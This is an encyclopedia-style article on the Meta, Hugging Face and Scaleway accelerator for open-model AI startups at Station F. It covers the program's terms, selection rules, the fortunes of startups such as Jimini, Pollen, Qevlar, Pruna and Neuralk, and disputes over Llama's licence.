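# The AI Startup Program of Meta, Hugging Face and Scaleway at Station F

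## What the program offered and how it chose startups

The AI Startup Program is an accelerator at Station F, a startup campus in Paris, for young companies that build products on AI models anyone can download and adapt. Meta, the American owner of Facebook and developer of the Llama language models, launched the program in November 2023 with Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and tools for working with them, and Scaleway, a French cloud company that rents out computing power. Each edition has had places for five startups. The first ran from January to June 2024 and took French startups, and the second ran from October 2024 to February 2025 and took startups from across the European Union. The third ran from January to June 2026 and focused on transport. SNCF Connect & Tech, the digital arm of the French national railway, was a partner in that edition, and Scaleway was not.

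The partners wrote most of the public information about the program's terms. Their announcements and application pages are good evidence of what they offered and asked for, but much weaker evidence of what any one startup received.

### Accelerators and open models

An accelerator takes in a group of young companies, gives them mentoring and training for a fixed number of months, and often ends with a "demo day" at which the founders pitch to investors. Accelerators differ in whether they take equity (shares in the companies) and in how much, according to the Kauffman Foundation's *Accelerators* (2020). *Innovation Accelerators* (2014), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, uses a stricter definition, under which an accelerator must invest money in exchange for equity. Meta and its partners advertised no investment and took no shares, so the AI Startup Program is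 an accelerator only in the broader sense.

Meta had run a similar program on the same campus before. In 2017, when it was still called Facebook, it announced a "Startup Garage" at Station F with 80 desks for 10 to 15 data-driven startups every six months. The Startup Garage also took no equity. Marinova (2017), in *Facebook Is Launching Its First Official Startup Incubator*, pointed out that a sponsor might instead get a chance to develop talent and spot possible acquisitions early. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, guessed that the company would learn more from the startups than they would from it. Meta gave neither reason when it announced the AI Startup Program, though both seem just as plausible for that program.

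The startups in the program work with foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A company that wants to sell an assistant for lawyers, for example, can fine-tune an existing model by training it a little further on legal texts, rather than train one from scratch. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. In data from April 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, found that open-weight models made up more than half of the foundation models on the market.

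"Open-source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system. Weights alone do not give them all of these freedoms. The Open Source Initiative argues that without the training code, or saved copies of the model from partway through training, outsiders cannot repeat the process or find out where a bias came in. The program's partners used "open-source AI", "open foundation models" and "open models" interchangeably and counted Llama among them, although its claim to be open source is disputed. "Open-weight" is usually the safer reading of these terms.

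### What each partner put in

A startup that uses a closed model sends its requests to the developer's servers and pays for each one. Using an open-weight model takes more work, because the startup has to pick a model, adapt it, and find processors to run it on. The program's offer is best understood as help with that extra work.

In its launch announcement, Meta (2023) promised startups technical mentoring by researchers, engineers and PhD students from FAIR, its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, which has a base in Paris. It did not specify how many hours of mentoring each startup could expect. The startups could use image and audio models as well as language models. Meta was also in charge of the program. HEC Paris, the business school that helped run it, wrote in a draft of the application page that Meta "operates" the program, and Station F (2023) announced it as "led by Meta".

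Hugging Face offered its platform, "privileged access" to its APIs (interfaces that let software use models), and advice from its engineers. For the third edition, HEC Paris' *AI Startup Program* (2025) advertised two hours a month with the Hugging Face teams. These consultations are useful for a company with a well-defined problem, but they do not place Hugging Face engineers inside the company. Hugging Face had also grown up at Station F before it moved to New York, so it was an example to the founders as well.

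Scaleway gave the startups compute credits, which are prepaid time on a cloud provider's processors, and its technical staff helped them with their infrastructure. Jeff Boudier, head of product at Hugging Face, said in a post by the chipmaker NVIDIA that the French startups in the first edition would be able to use the H100s in Scaleway's cluster, which were then among the most sought-after chips for AI. Damien Lucas, Scaleway's chief executive, said in 2024 that the cluster had several thousand H100s and was the largest in Europe. He also stressed that the startups could use it without any data leaving the continent.

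In *Yet another startup competition*, a Scaleway article from the summer of 2024, company employee P. Condamine wrote that Scaleway had supplied computing power and technical expertise during the first edition and was working closely with three of the five startups. He was writing to attract applicants for the next edition, so his account is not an independent assessment.

The partners did not publish the value of the credits. The amount matters because, according to Condamine, the cost of training and running language models is one of the main burdens on an AI startup. The nearest comparison is Scaleway's separate program for startups in general, which offers up to €36,000 in cloud credits, or €42,000 for members of Nvidia's startup program. The five companies in each edition may have received more or less.

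The HEC Paris Incubator, based at Station F, provided business help. HEC Paris (2025) describes it as a program for achieving in four months what would normally take a year. For the second edition, it offered help with sales, bringing a product to market, and fundraising strategy, as well as a network of more than 700 business experts and introductions to investors.

Station F gave the startups free desks and access to its community and events. Marinova reported in 2017 that founders would pay €195 a month for a desk there. At that price, four desks for four months would cost about €3,100. Being around other startups may have been worth more. The campus houses about 1,000 startups a year, and its director, Roxanne Varza, counted 30 programs there in October 2024. Microsoft had announced a generative AI program at Station F a few weeks before Meta announced its own.

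Xavier Niel, a French telecoms billionaire, bought an old freight station, spent €250 million turning it into Station F, and owns 96% of the telecoms group iliad, according to Walt (2025) in *This hacker-turned telecom mogul could be Europe’s tech savior*. Scaleway is iliad's AI computing subsidiary, as Marchandon and Latrache (2026) noted in the Reuters report *French telco Iliad's core profit rises 2% on Italy strength*. Niel's venture capital firm, Kima Ventures, also backed Hugging Face, so he had a link to three of the five organizations around the startups. Meta did not mention him in its 2023 and 2024 announcements. The partners have not explained how they came together, and these links do not show that Niel arranged the partnership or that Scaleway was a poor choice. However, a startup that stayed with Scaleway after its credits ran out would be paying a company owned by Station F's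 founder.

### What the partners said they wanted

In November 2023, Meta said the program was meant to speed up the adoption of open-source AI among French startups, so that the French economy would get the "economic and technological benefits" of open models. Meta (2024) opened the program to the whole EU in June 2024, with the aim of bringing the same benefits to startups in all the member states. The Next Web's *Meta's new accelerator for European AI startups* (2024) reported remarks that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made to an Italian newspaper. Clegg said it was an "enormous problem" for Europe that all the big AI companies were Chinese or American, and he presented the accelerator as part of a possible answer.

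The program's goals for the startups themselves were more practical. Meta's *European AI Startup Program* (2024), the application page for the second edition, lists faster development and a shorter time to market. HEC Paris's draft adds building first use cases and improving the startups' models.

Faster adoption of open models and a shorter time to market mostly go together, and Condamine gave the usual reasons. An open model gives a young company more control over cost and over where the model runs, and it is easier to customize. He thought fine-tuning an open model was much easier than fine-tuning one from OpenAI. But the two goals can conflict when a startup already has a working product on a closed model. To switch, it has to rebuild and retest part of the product, which could take up much of a four-month program. The partners did not discuss this case, even though in their rules they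 invited such companies to apply.

Each partner also stood to gain from the adoption it was promoting. Meta wants developers to build on Llama, and in the June announcement its head of EU affairs, Marco Pancini, cited millions of downloads of the Llama models as proof of their effect. Hugging Face hosts open models, and Scaleway sells the computing they run on. Such interests are normal for a corporate accelerator and do not make the aims insincere. The aims would be easier to judge if the partners had set public targets beyond the five places, such as how many companies should move to open models, how much time should be saved, or how much the French or European economy should benefit. With five startups per edition, the program could affect a whole economy only through example and publicity.

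### How a startup got in

The fullest public account of the rules is the application page for the second edition. Meta and its partners charged no fee and took no equity. In return they asked for a company that was already some way along. An applicant needed:

- an AI product in at least a first working version (a "minimum viable product") that clients had already tested;
- an open-source foundation model underneath it, or "a desire to migrate" to one;
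- technical problems that the team had already identified, so that the mentors would have something definite to work on;
- a technical team member, such as a chief technology officer or a data scientist, who could commit to the whole program;
- secured funding or consistent revenue;
- a base in the EU, and the ability to come to "bi-monthly" mentoring sessions at Station F, which in a four-month program presumably meant twice a month.

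These conditions ruled out founders who had only an idea. The demand for funding or revenue is understandable, because Meta listed no cash grant or travel money, and a team from outside France would have to support itself and get to Paris regularly. But the conditions also make the program harder to evaluate. Companies with tested products, clients and money in the bank start with better prospects than most startups, so their later success alone is weak evidence of what the mentoring and credits added.

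Applications were open from June 24 to August 16, 2024, and reviewers had until August 28 to read them. The finalists pitched in Paris on September 5 and 6, and the organizers planned to notify the winners the following week.

Meta specified which slides the pitch should include, with limits that add up to 15 slides. Most were to cover customers' needs, the market, the business model, and the team. Two were for the technical challenge, where founders had to describe their technology, the AI models they used, the datasets they trained on, and the obstacles they had encountered.

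Each finalist then had eight minutes to present up to 15 slides and twelve minutes to answer questions, after which the jury deliberated for ten minutes. The jurors were executives from Meta, Hugging Face and Scaleway, and staff from the HEC Paris Incubator. Every finalist was to receive written feedback with the result.

Meta published six criteria for the jury:

- founding team;
- market potential;
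- value proposition, meaning what the product does for the customer;
- technology readiness level, which Meta glossed as the maturity of the product times the maturity of its market;
- roadmap;
- quality of the pitch.

The list of selection criteria included no weights, so an outsider cannot tell whether a strong team could make up for a weak product. With small changes, the list would work for a startup competition in almost any industry.

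The list of selection criteria does not include openness. Higher up on the same page, Meta did write that the panel would choose projects by their "use of open foundation models and integration plans", and the jurors may well have weighed this when they picked the finalists. Formally, though, openness was a condition of entry, and an applicant could meet it by intending to use open models. From the start, in the 2023 launch announcement, companies needed only to show a "willingness to integrate" such models. TechCrunch's reporter remarked at the time on how low this bar was, in a passage preserved in Slashdot's *Meta Taps Hugging Face For Startup Accelerator* (2023). HEC Paris used nearly the same wording for the third edition. The published rules set no deadline for adopting open models and no penalty for never doing so. They also do not define "open-source" or list acceptable licences.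 They do not require Llama, and The Next Web named Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, as another model that would qualify.

None of the program's requirements or selection criteria concerned safety. Applicants did not have to explain how their product might fail or be misused, or describe any testing for either. The slide about training data came closest, and jurors could raise the subject in their twelve minutes of questions. A place in the program therefore does not show that anyone had examined a startup's product for safety. This omission is normal for a business accelerator, but it matters somewhat more with open-weight models than with closed ones, because a company that runs and fine-tunes its own copy can weaken the safeguards the original developer trained into it, on purpose or by accident, without the developer noticing.

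No listed rule required the startups to release their own work. A company could fine-tune an open-weight model on private data, using Scaleway's processors and FAIR's advice, and sell the result as a closed product while still meeting every published condition. This fits Meta's announced aim of getting more companies to use open models.

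## The first edition: five French startups, January to June 2024

Station F announced the program on November 8, 2023, with a December 1 deadline for applications to the first edition. Jimini AI, one of the winners, reported more than a hundred applications for the five places. The partners do not seem to have published a number, although Condamine of Scaleway recalled "a lot of applications".

Besides Jimini, which made a legal assistant, the winners were Pollen Robotics (humanoid robots), Qevlar AI (software for investigating security alerts), Fringuant (a sizing service for online clothes shops) and Kartoon (an app for making comics). The five had little in common beyond being French and working with AI. Only Jimini publicly described in detail what it wanted from the program, so the aims of the other four can only be guessed from their products.

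### Jimini AI and the case for open models

Lawyers use Jimini's assistant to research the law, ask questions about long documents, and draft contracts. The company started in 2023 at Entrepreneur First, its first investor. It raised money shortly before the program began. Tech.eu's *Jimini AI, an AI co-pilot for legal professionals raises €1.9M* (2023) puts the amount at €1.9 million, although Jimini has also given it as €2.7 million. The investors included Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, so Jimini had a link to one of the program's partners before it was selected. There is no sign that Wolf had a say in the selection.

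Jimini used open models mainly for confidentiality. Lawyers have a duty of professional secrecy, and a startup that runs an open-weight model on machines it rents in France can avoid sending a client's contract to the model's developer.

Raphaël Arroche, the chief executive, said this was why Jimini AI had followed an open-source strategy from the start. He and Stéphane Béreux, the chief technology officer, hoped that Meta's experts would help them fine-tune their model for legal questions and that Hugging Face would help them deploy it. Scaleway mattered because Jimini's clients did not want their information sent to data centers abroad.

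During the program, however, Jimini did at least some of its fine-tuning with models from Mistral, a French competitor of Meta. Jimini AI's *Legal Finetuning in collaboration with the Mistral models* (2024), a post from late May, describes two experiments. In the first, Jimini used a dataset of Belgian statutes and reported that the model's legal answers became 20% more accurate. The new version referred to specific articles of law, where the earlier one had often been vague. In the second, Jimini used 35,000 European legal documents to improve translation between French and German. Bilingual legal experts judged 94% of the new translations at least as good as the old ones. That figure includes ties, so it may overstate the improvement.

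Jimini credited Mistral in this post and did not mention Meta, Hugging Face or Scaleway. Meta's researchers may still have helped with other work, but there seems to be no comparable account of what they contributed.

In *Building a RAG system for lawyers*, a talk at a Scaleway conference, Béreux explained how the assistant worked. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software first searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, then gives them to the language model along with the user's question. Jimini ran open-source models on Scaleway's servers and constrained the form of the answers so that they had to cite their sources. Béreux presented the system as an alternative to proprietary AI.

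By 2026, Jimini was also using proprietary AI. In its privacy policy of August 19, 2026, the company told users that their questions might go to Mistral, OpenAI, or Google Cloud, which runs Anthropic's Claude models for Jimini. Claude and most of OpenAI's models are closed. Jimini may still run some open-weight models itself. On its website, it advertises a "multi-model architecture" that uses the best models on the market for each task.

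Jimini now protects confidentiality mostly through contracts. All three providers process the text inside the EU and have agreed not to keep it or train on it. Jimini stores its data in France, but some client text leaves the country for processing because the Claude models run in Belgium, according to the terms of use that Jimini AI issued in September 2026. This is a significant change from 2024. A startup that relies on a no-retention agreement has to trust the model's developer with client data, which it would not need to do if it ran its own copy of the model. Jimini seems to have accepted this in exchange for access to more models.

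Jimini's relationship with Scaleway has lasted better. Scaleway still hosts Jimini's platform, and it joined a Jimini-led consortium that won €5 million in a competition run by Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. Jimini said the consortium would build an assistant for drafting legal documents. The money was for the whole project, which also included the law firm Gide, the data company Kili Technology and a research institute at the EDHEC business school. Scaleway's role in Jimini's later history is easier to trace than Meta's or Hugging Face's, though Jimini may have been a Scaleway customer before the program.

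Jimini has also found large clients. In April 2025, it announced that it was working with the legal department of the shipping group CMA CGM. Gide began deploying the assistant across all its offices in September 2025, after long testing. In June 2026, Tech.eu's *Jimini AI*, a funding database entry, still listed no investment round after the one in November 2023.

### Pollen Robotics and its sale to Hugging Face

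Pollen Robotics was much older than a typical accelerator startup. Former researchers at Inria, France's national computer science institute, started it in 2016. In 2022 it came second in the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, an international contest for remotely operated robots. Its main product, Reachy 2, is a humanoid robot with two arms and a wheeled base. Research laboratories can buy one for $70,000 and modify its software.

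Meta said Pollen was using Llama and Segment Anything, a Meta model that picks out objects in images. It did not explain how the two models worked together, but a natural arrangement would be for Llama to interpret an instruction and Segment Anything to locate the object that the robot should pick up. Meta did not say which models any of the other startups used.

Hugging Face announced on April 14, 2025 that it was buying Pollen. *AI company Hugging Face buys humanoid robot company Pollen Robotics* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the two founders and about 20 employees would join Hugging Face. Pollen had raised €2.5 million from investors by then. Hugging Face did not disclose the price, so it is unclear whether those investors made money.

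The program may have contributed to the sale, since the buyer, Hugging Face, was one of its partners. The dates give this idea some support. According to Hugging Face's timeline (2025), the company hired Remi Cadene, a former Tesla robotics researcher, in March 2024 and released LeRobot, its open-source robotics software, in May. In June it worked with Pollen to make Reachy 2 the first open-source robot to run on LeRobot. This all happened while Pollen was in the program and had access to Hugging Face's engineers. The program could easily have introduced the two companies, or at least made it easier for them to work together.

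But Hugging Face also had reasons to buy Pollen that had nothing to do with the program. It was moving into robotics anyway, and Wolf told Kahn that he wanted robots to be open source, partly because outsiders can check open software for security holes. Pollen had been building open-source robots for years and had won a prize for its work. The two companies may even have known each other before January 2024. Neither Hugging Face's announcement nor Kahn's article mentions the program, but this is only weak evidence that it played no part, since companies rarely list everything that led to a deal. The program may have helped, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

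### Qevlar AI and its $30 million round

Qevlar AI, founded in Paris in 2023, sells software to security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computer systems for attacks. Monitoring tools send these teams a constant stream of alerts, and an analyst has to work out which ones are real threats. According to Arghire's *Qevlar AI Raises $10 Million for Autonomous Investigation Platform*, the software automates this work by pulling data about an alert from the customer's existing tools, assessing the incident, and writing a report with recommended next steps.

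Qevlar has raised by far the most money of the five. Axios' *Qevlar AI raises $30M to help security operations* (2026) reported in March that the investment firms Partech and Forgepoint Capital International had led a $30 million round, which brought the company's total to $45 million. Qevlar had about 300 customers, including Mercedes-Benz, and planned to double its staff to about 110 by the end of the year. It was also considering moving its headquarters to New York.

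The case for crediting the program is weaker for Qevlar than for Pollen. Qevlar had already raised €4.5 million in 2023, before the program began, according to Incubateur HEC Paris' *40 best-performing startups in 2024* (2024). It raised the $30 million almost two years after the program ended. By then it had closed the $10 million round that Arghire reported, and Forgepoint, which had co-led that round, was investing again. An investor in that position can judge the company by its sales and customers, so a few months of mentoring in 2024 would probably have little influence on its decision. Comparing Qevlar with similar startups that applied and narrowly missed out would help show whether the program made a difference, but the partners have not published a list of those startups.

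Qevlar's success is also poor evidence for open models in particular. Meta said only that the company was "focused on strengthening cybersecurity", and neither Axios nor Arghire reported which models it uses.

### Fringuant and Kartoon

Fringuant tries to stop people from ordering clothes that do not fit. Colissimo, the French post office's parcel service and a Fringuant partner, describes the process in the article *Fringuant ensures that every order is delivered in the perfect size*. Shoppers enter their height and weight and take a selfie of their face and shoulders. Fringuant's software estimates up to 20 body measurements, compares them with the garment's dimensions and fabric, and recommends a size. Colissimo puts the margin of error at less than two centimeters. Since the selfie does not show the waist, hips or legs, the software has to predict those measurements from the shopper's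 face, shoulders, height and weight.

*FRINGUANT*, a profile by the French export agency Business France, describes the technology as "supported by Meta". The software uses a vision transformer, a type of neural network for analyzing images, that is small enough to run in the shopper's browser. This is good for privacy and means Fringuant pays almost nothing for each additional user. It also suggests that Scaleway's processors would have been more useful to Fringuant for training its model than running it. Business France does not say whether Fringuant built on an open model or trained its own.

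Fringuant was still offering its service in May 2026. Its website displayed the names of fashion brands including Maje, Sandro and Zadig & Voltaire, and the company claimed there that its service reduced returns by 42% on average. It did not explain how it had calculated this number or what the returns were compared with. There is no public record of a large funding round or a sale of the company.

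Kartoon, the hardest of the five startups to trace, made Toongether, an app for people who want to create comics but cannot draw. Users choose characters, backgrounds and props from a library, arrange them with AI tools, and share the results with other users. Scaleway emphasized the app's appeal to Generation Z. It is unclear which AI models the app used.

The last public trace of Kartoon seems to be the App Store page for its app, *Toongether*, as it stood in September 2025. The app was free and had three ratings, all five stars. It was at version 0.21.0, and developers usually use numbers below 1.0 for unfinished products. Kartoon has not announced a closure, so it may still be operating, but nothing suggests that *Toongether* found a large audience.

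Scaleway said it was working closely with three of the startups in the summer of 2024: Fringuant, Kartoon and Jimini. Pollen and Qevlar, the two with the most visible outcomes, were not among them, which is another reason to doubt that Scaleway's computing power explains those outcomes.

### Three places in the Future 40

In November 2024, five months after the first edition ended, Station F published its annual Future 40, a list of the startups it considers the best-performing on campus. The list included Jimini, Pollen and Qevlar, but not Fringuant or Kartoon. Station F (2024) said it chose the 40 from more than 1,000 startups, or about the top 4%. At that rate, a random group of five startups would have no members on the list about four times out of five, so three is far more than expected by chance.

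The Future 40 is better evidence that the program chose promising startups than that it improved them. Reviewers had already picked the five from more than a hundred applicants, and Station F was probably looking for many of the same qualities when it made its list. Station F is also not a neutral judge, because it hosts the program and, since 2022, has invested in ten companies from each year's list.

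Programs other than Meta's could also claim credit for these companies. Incubateur HEC Paris counted all three among the 17 startups on the list that belonged to the "HEC ecosystem", a broad category that included HEC students, alumni and anyone who had taken part in one of its programs. Jimini had also been through Entrepreneur First, so at least three organizations could present it as one of their successes.

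## The European edition of 2024–25 and the third edition of 2026

More than 150 startups from 20 countries applied for the second edition, according to Meta, which named the five winners in October 2024. The acceptance rate was about 3%, slightly lower than for the first edition, when Jimini reported more than a hundred applicants. Applications rose only modestly even though the program had just opened to 26 more countries. The regular trips to Paris may have deterred some founders.

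Meta gave the dates as October 2024 to February 2025, which fits the four months it had advertised to applicants. In June, however, Meta and The Next Web had both given a September start, and SNCF Connect & Tech (2025) later put the length at six months.

Batisia and Neuralk-AI were French, Pruna was French and German, Kodex AI was German, and Vocal Image was Estonian. Three of the five were wholly or partly French, although this edition was supposed to take the program beyond France. Most of the strong applications may have come from France, but Meta did not break down the applicants by country. A team already working in Paris could also attend the mentoring sessions much more easily than one from Tallinn.

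Three of the five companies, Batisia, Kodex AI and Vocal Image, each applied AI to a particular job and sold the result to people outside the AI industry. The other two, Neuralk and Pruna, made models and tools for other companies' technical teams.

### Batisia, Kodex AI and Vocal Image

Batisia makes an assistant for property developers and construction firms. Meta said that Batisia builds "tailor-made solutions" on open-source AI, which suggests separate work for each client rather than a single app for all of them. Open-weight models suit this approach because the company can adapt a separate copy for each client.

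Kodex AI sells compliance software to financial institutions. It fine-tunes open models on regulatory texts so they can work out, for example, what a new rule requires of a bank. Meta said the goal was to "fully automate" such tasks. A fine-tuned model learns the rules as they stood when the company trained it, and financial rules change often, so Kodex would probably also need to give the model current texts to read, as Jimini does for its lawyers. Meta did not explain how Kodex handled rule changes, and it gave no accuracy figures.

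Vocal Image is speech-coaching software for the general public that offers guided voice lessons, vocal exercises and feedback. An open-weight speech model could transcribe a recording and time the pauses, but Meta mentioned open models only in general terms for the whole group and did not say which ones Vocal Image used.

For companies like these, the model is one part of the product, and customers may never know which model it uses. This makes it fairly easy to adopt an open model and to add closed ones later, as Jimini did.

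### Pruna and the cost of running a model

Pruna's software makes AI models smaller, faster and cheaper to run. It combines several methods:

- Pruning removes parts of the model that contribute little to its output.
- Quantization stores the weights less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on a cheaper chip.
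- Caching keeps intermediate results so that the model does not have to compute them again.
- Compilation translates the model into instructions that suit a particular chip.

Some of these methods make the output worse, so the software also measures the loss of quality. According to NeuronFeed, a directory of AI companies, Pruna made a Llama model about eight times smaller.

Pruna depends on open models more than the other winners do. Pruning or quantizing a model requires access to its weights, so Pruna's customers must either run open-weight models or have trained their own. Every startup that moves from a closed model to an open one is a potential customer.

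On November 18, about seven weeks after the program started, *Pruna AI secures $6.5 million to optimize machine learning models* (Charpentier and Sinig, 2024) announced the company's seed round, led by the investment firm EQT Ventures. Rounds of this size usually take a while to negotiate, so the mentoring probably came too late to make much difference, though being selected may have helped a little.

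The investors included two with close ties to the campus: Xavier Niel's Kima Ventures and Station F's director, Roxanne Varza, who invested as an individual. In Meta's announcement a month earlier, Varza had said that the five winners were "set to become AI leaders in Europe and globally". There is no sign that she helped to choose the winners, but she had a personal interest in at least one of them.

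In March 2025, the month after the program ended, Pruna released its framework as open-source software. It kept a paid enterprise version with an agent that automates the optimization once the user has set the criteria, according to Best of AI's *Pruna AI open sources its AI model optimization framework* (2025), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The release is the clearest case of a company from the second edition sharing its work with other users of open models. It is unclear whether the program's mentors encouraged it. Pruna also had a commercial reason, since developers who try the free version may later pay for the enterprise version.

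Pruna has since begun to make its own models. AI Engineer's company profile *Pruna AI* lists a family of image models and a video model that customers use on Pruna's servers, along with tools for trying on clothes virtually and animating talking avatars. Another image generator, Pruna AI's *P-Image-OSS*, is based on MiniMax-H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. The program was meant for startups that build products on someone else's model, as Pruna now does.

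### Neuralk-AI and its models for tables

Neuralk works with tables, such as product catalogs, customer records and order histories. Companies base many decisions on such data, but language models handle it badly. Antoine Moissenot, an engineer, and Alexandre Pasquiou, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, founded the company in 2023 and first targeted retailers.

In February 2025, as the program was ending, Neuralk raised $4 million in a round led by Fly Ventures. Tech.eu's *Neuralk-AI raises $4M to build foundation models for critical commerce data* (2025) lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face among the investors. Wolf may have met Neuralk through the program, but he did not need it to find French AI startups, since he had backed Jimini before it entered. Neuralk was already working with the supermarket chains E.Leclerc and Auchan and with Mirakl, which makes software for online marketplaces.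 Mirakl's chief executive and chief technology officer both invested, according to École polytechnique's *Neuralk-AI, co-founded by an X, pioneers AI for structured data* (2025). Their investment is a better sign of demand for the product than a place in an accelerator. In September 2026, Tech.eu's funding database still listed only this round for Neuralk.

Neuralk's technology has changed since it joined the program. In 2024, Meta said the company used graph neural networks, which represent data as points joined by links, and that these were good at finding similar items. Neuralk later moved to "tabular foundation models", which predict a missing column in a table they have never seen. A shop could give such a model a list of past customers, marked by whether they had left, and use it to predict which current customers are likely to leave. With older methods, the shop would have to train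 and tune a new model for each question.

*Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza, Cancedda and colleagues, 2026) describes how Neuralk trained its latest models, called Seldon, entirely on artificial tables. A program generates each table by drawing a random network of causes and effects, computing each value from the values that cause it, and taking the columns from the result. The model receives the answers for some rows and has to predict them for the rest. After training on many such tables, it can do the same with a real one in a single pass. This works well to the extent that the real table resembles the artificial ones.

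The results are strong for a company with so little recorded funding. In November 2026, Seldon ranked fourth and the much smaller Seldon-Mini seventh among 109 entries on TabArena, a public leaderboard run by an independent group. Seldon was 67 rating points behind a model from NVIDIA, and its margin of error overlapped with those of all three entries above it. Neuralk's best model, Seldon+, ranked first on 124 datasets, but that result deserves less weight because Neuralk chose the datasets and ran the tests.

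Seldon does not fit the program's open-model condition very well, because Neuralk trained it from scratch. Neuralk borrowed mostly from published research, including the designs of earlier tabular models. The jury may have read the condition loosely, or Neuralk may have relied on an open model in 2024.

Neuralk eventually released open weights for Seldon-Mini and Seldon, which anyone who accepts the terms can download from Hugging Face. Seldon-Mini's license allows internal business use, but Seldon's allows only non-commercial research and evaluation, so Seldon is not open-source under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Seldon+ is available only through Neuralk's own service, and the company has not disclosed its size. Neuralk seems to have been even less open earlier, since *NEURALK AI*, a company profile by Artefact, calls Neuralk's previous model, NICL, "proprietary".

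Pruna and Neuralk both ended up letting people download part of their work for free and charging for the best version. A free release can win users for a young company, so they might well have done this without the program.

By 2026, Neuralk was also working closely with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, a competitor of Scaleway. In June, Amazon chose Neuralk as one of seven startups to exhibit at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, and said that Neuralk would show Seldon "deployed in customers' AWS environments", meaning the space that customers rent on AWS. A company that already keeps its tables there can use Seldon without moving them, which is probably much of the appeal. Amazon said that all seven startups relied on its cloud to train and run their models, though Neuralk may use other clouds too.

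Customers can also buy access through Amazon's online marketplace. Neuralk lists an "annual platform license" there for $50,000, although the price appears under a heading for a one-month contract.

### The third edition and the railway's problems

Meta, Hugging Face and SNCF Connect & Tech announced the third edition on September 25, 2025. SNCF Connect & Tech runs the SNCF Connect website and app, which sold 226 million tickets in 2024. The program was again for startups based in France, although a foreign company could apply through a French subsidiary. It was to run for six months, in French.

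The new partner changed what the startups would work on. Applicants to the second edition had to bring technical problems of their own. In the third, according to HEC Paris, the startups would work on use cases proposed by SNCF Connect & Tech, which fell under eight headings. Several were about travel:

- connecting trains with small transport operators that have few digital services;
- encouraging people to choose greener transport;
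- guiding visually impaired passengers by voice or vibration;
- predicting delays from weather, strikes and past data.

SNCF Connect & Tech also wanted help with problems that had little to do with trains: finding sales leads, combining business data from different systems, and writing documentation for its software. Almost any large company could have set these problems. They may have been more attractive to startups, because a startup could sell a good documentation tool to thousands of companies, while few organizations need to predict train delays.

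The main attraction was data. HEC Paris promised "full access to selected datasets" and the chance to test products in real conditions. A startup that wants to predict delays needs detailed records of past delays, which are hard to get without a transport company's help. SNCF Connect & Tech could also become a customer, although HEC Paris did not promise contracts. A startup risked taking six months to fit its product to one company's needs and then having nobody else to sell it to.

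The program appeared to offer less technical help than before. The two hours a month with Hugging Face come to about twelve hours over the whole program. Meta's experts would still give guidance, but neither HEC Paris nor SNCF Connect & Tech mentioned FAIR, whose researchers had mentored the earlier startups. Scaleway was no longer a partner, and neither organization explained why or advertised compute credits from anyone else. Unless the partners arranged something privately, the startups had to pay for their own processors, a disadvantage in a program that asks them to run open models.

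The only Meta contact HEC Paris listed was a public policy manager for AI and privacy. Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice president for public policy in Europe, spoke for the company when it named the second edition's winners. The program seems to have been at least partly the work of Meta's policy staff, who were also handling the company's dispute with EU regulators.

HEC Paris planned to choose five winners after a day of pitches on November 17, 2025, start the program on January 8, 2026, and hold a demo day at the end of June. There seems to be no public list of the winners, although Meta named all five winners of the second edition in the month it began in 2024. There also seems to be no public report of the demo day or of whether SNCF Connect & Tech adopted any of the startups' products.

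### F/ai, a larger program on the same campus

Five days after the planned start of the third edition, Station F began its own AI program, called F/ai. Station F (2026) announced in February that the first group had 20 startups, four times as many as an edition of the AI Startup Program. Station F took recommendations from founders, partners and investors instead of applications, and looked for teams that could reach €1 million in revenue within six months.

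F/ai launched with 24 partners, including Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and three sellers of closed models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). Eight were investment firms, among them Niel's Kima Ventures. Scaleway was absent here too, while its French competitor OVHcloud took part. Station F did not mention any requirement to use open models.

F/ai is probably more useful for a founder who has not settled on a model, because its partners include most of the leading suppliers and several possible investors. But a startup without connections can apply to the AI Startup Program, which also suits a company that has already decided to run an open model and needs help with that. Meta leads the AI Startup Program and can make open models a condition of entry, whereas in F/ai it competes for the startups' attention with the companies whose closed models it wants them to avoid.

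In July 2026, Station F added six partners and a week in San Francisco for the second group, which was due to start in September. It also reported that the first 20 startups had raised $34 million in pre-seed funding, an average of $1.7 million each. More than 80% of the founders had started a company before, which tends to make raising money easier with or without an accelerator. Station F did not report how many of the startups had reached €1 million in revenue.

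## The program in Europe's arguments over open-weight AI

Meta and its partners promoted the program as a way to spread "open-source AI" in Europe. The Open Source Initiative says Meta's Llama models are not open source. Journalists doubted that a program led by an American company could make Europe more independent, and AI researchers disagree about whether companies should release the weights of capable models. Most of these critics had Meta in mind and few were writing about the program itself, but their arguments bear on what the startups could use and what they risked by using it.

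### Llama's license and the open-source definition

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, under which a license may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of activity. It first objected to Meta's use of the term "open source" in 2023, over Llama 2. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it wrote that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

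Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the models free of charge, but with conditions:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.2 came out has to ask for a separate license, which Meta can refuse.
- Users have to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which rules out certain activities.
- Products that contain Llama must display the words "Built with Llama", and the name of any published model trained on Llama's output must begin with "Llama".
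- A company that sues over Llama, claiming that it infringes the company's intellectual property, loses its license.

The limit of 700 million users hardly matters to a startup with a first product, but the use policy might. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that no company may use Llama to operate critical infrastructure, and gives highways, bridges, tunnels and utilities as examples. A startup in the railway edition could probably have built a travel assistant on Llama, but software for controlling signals would have been a problem.

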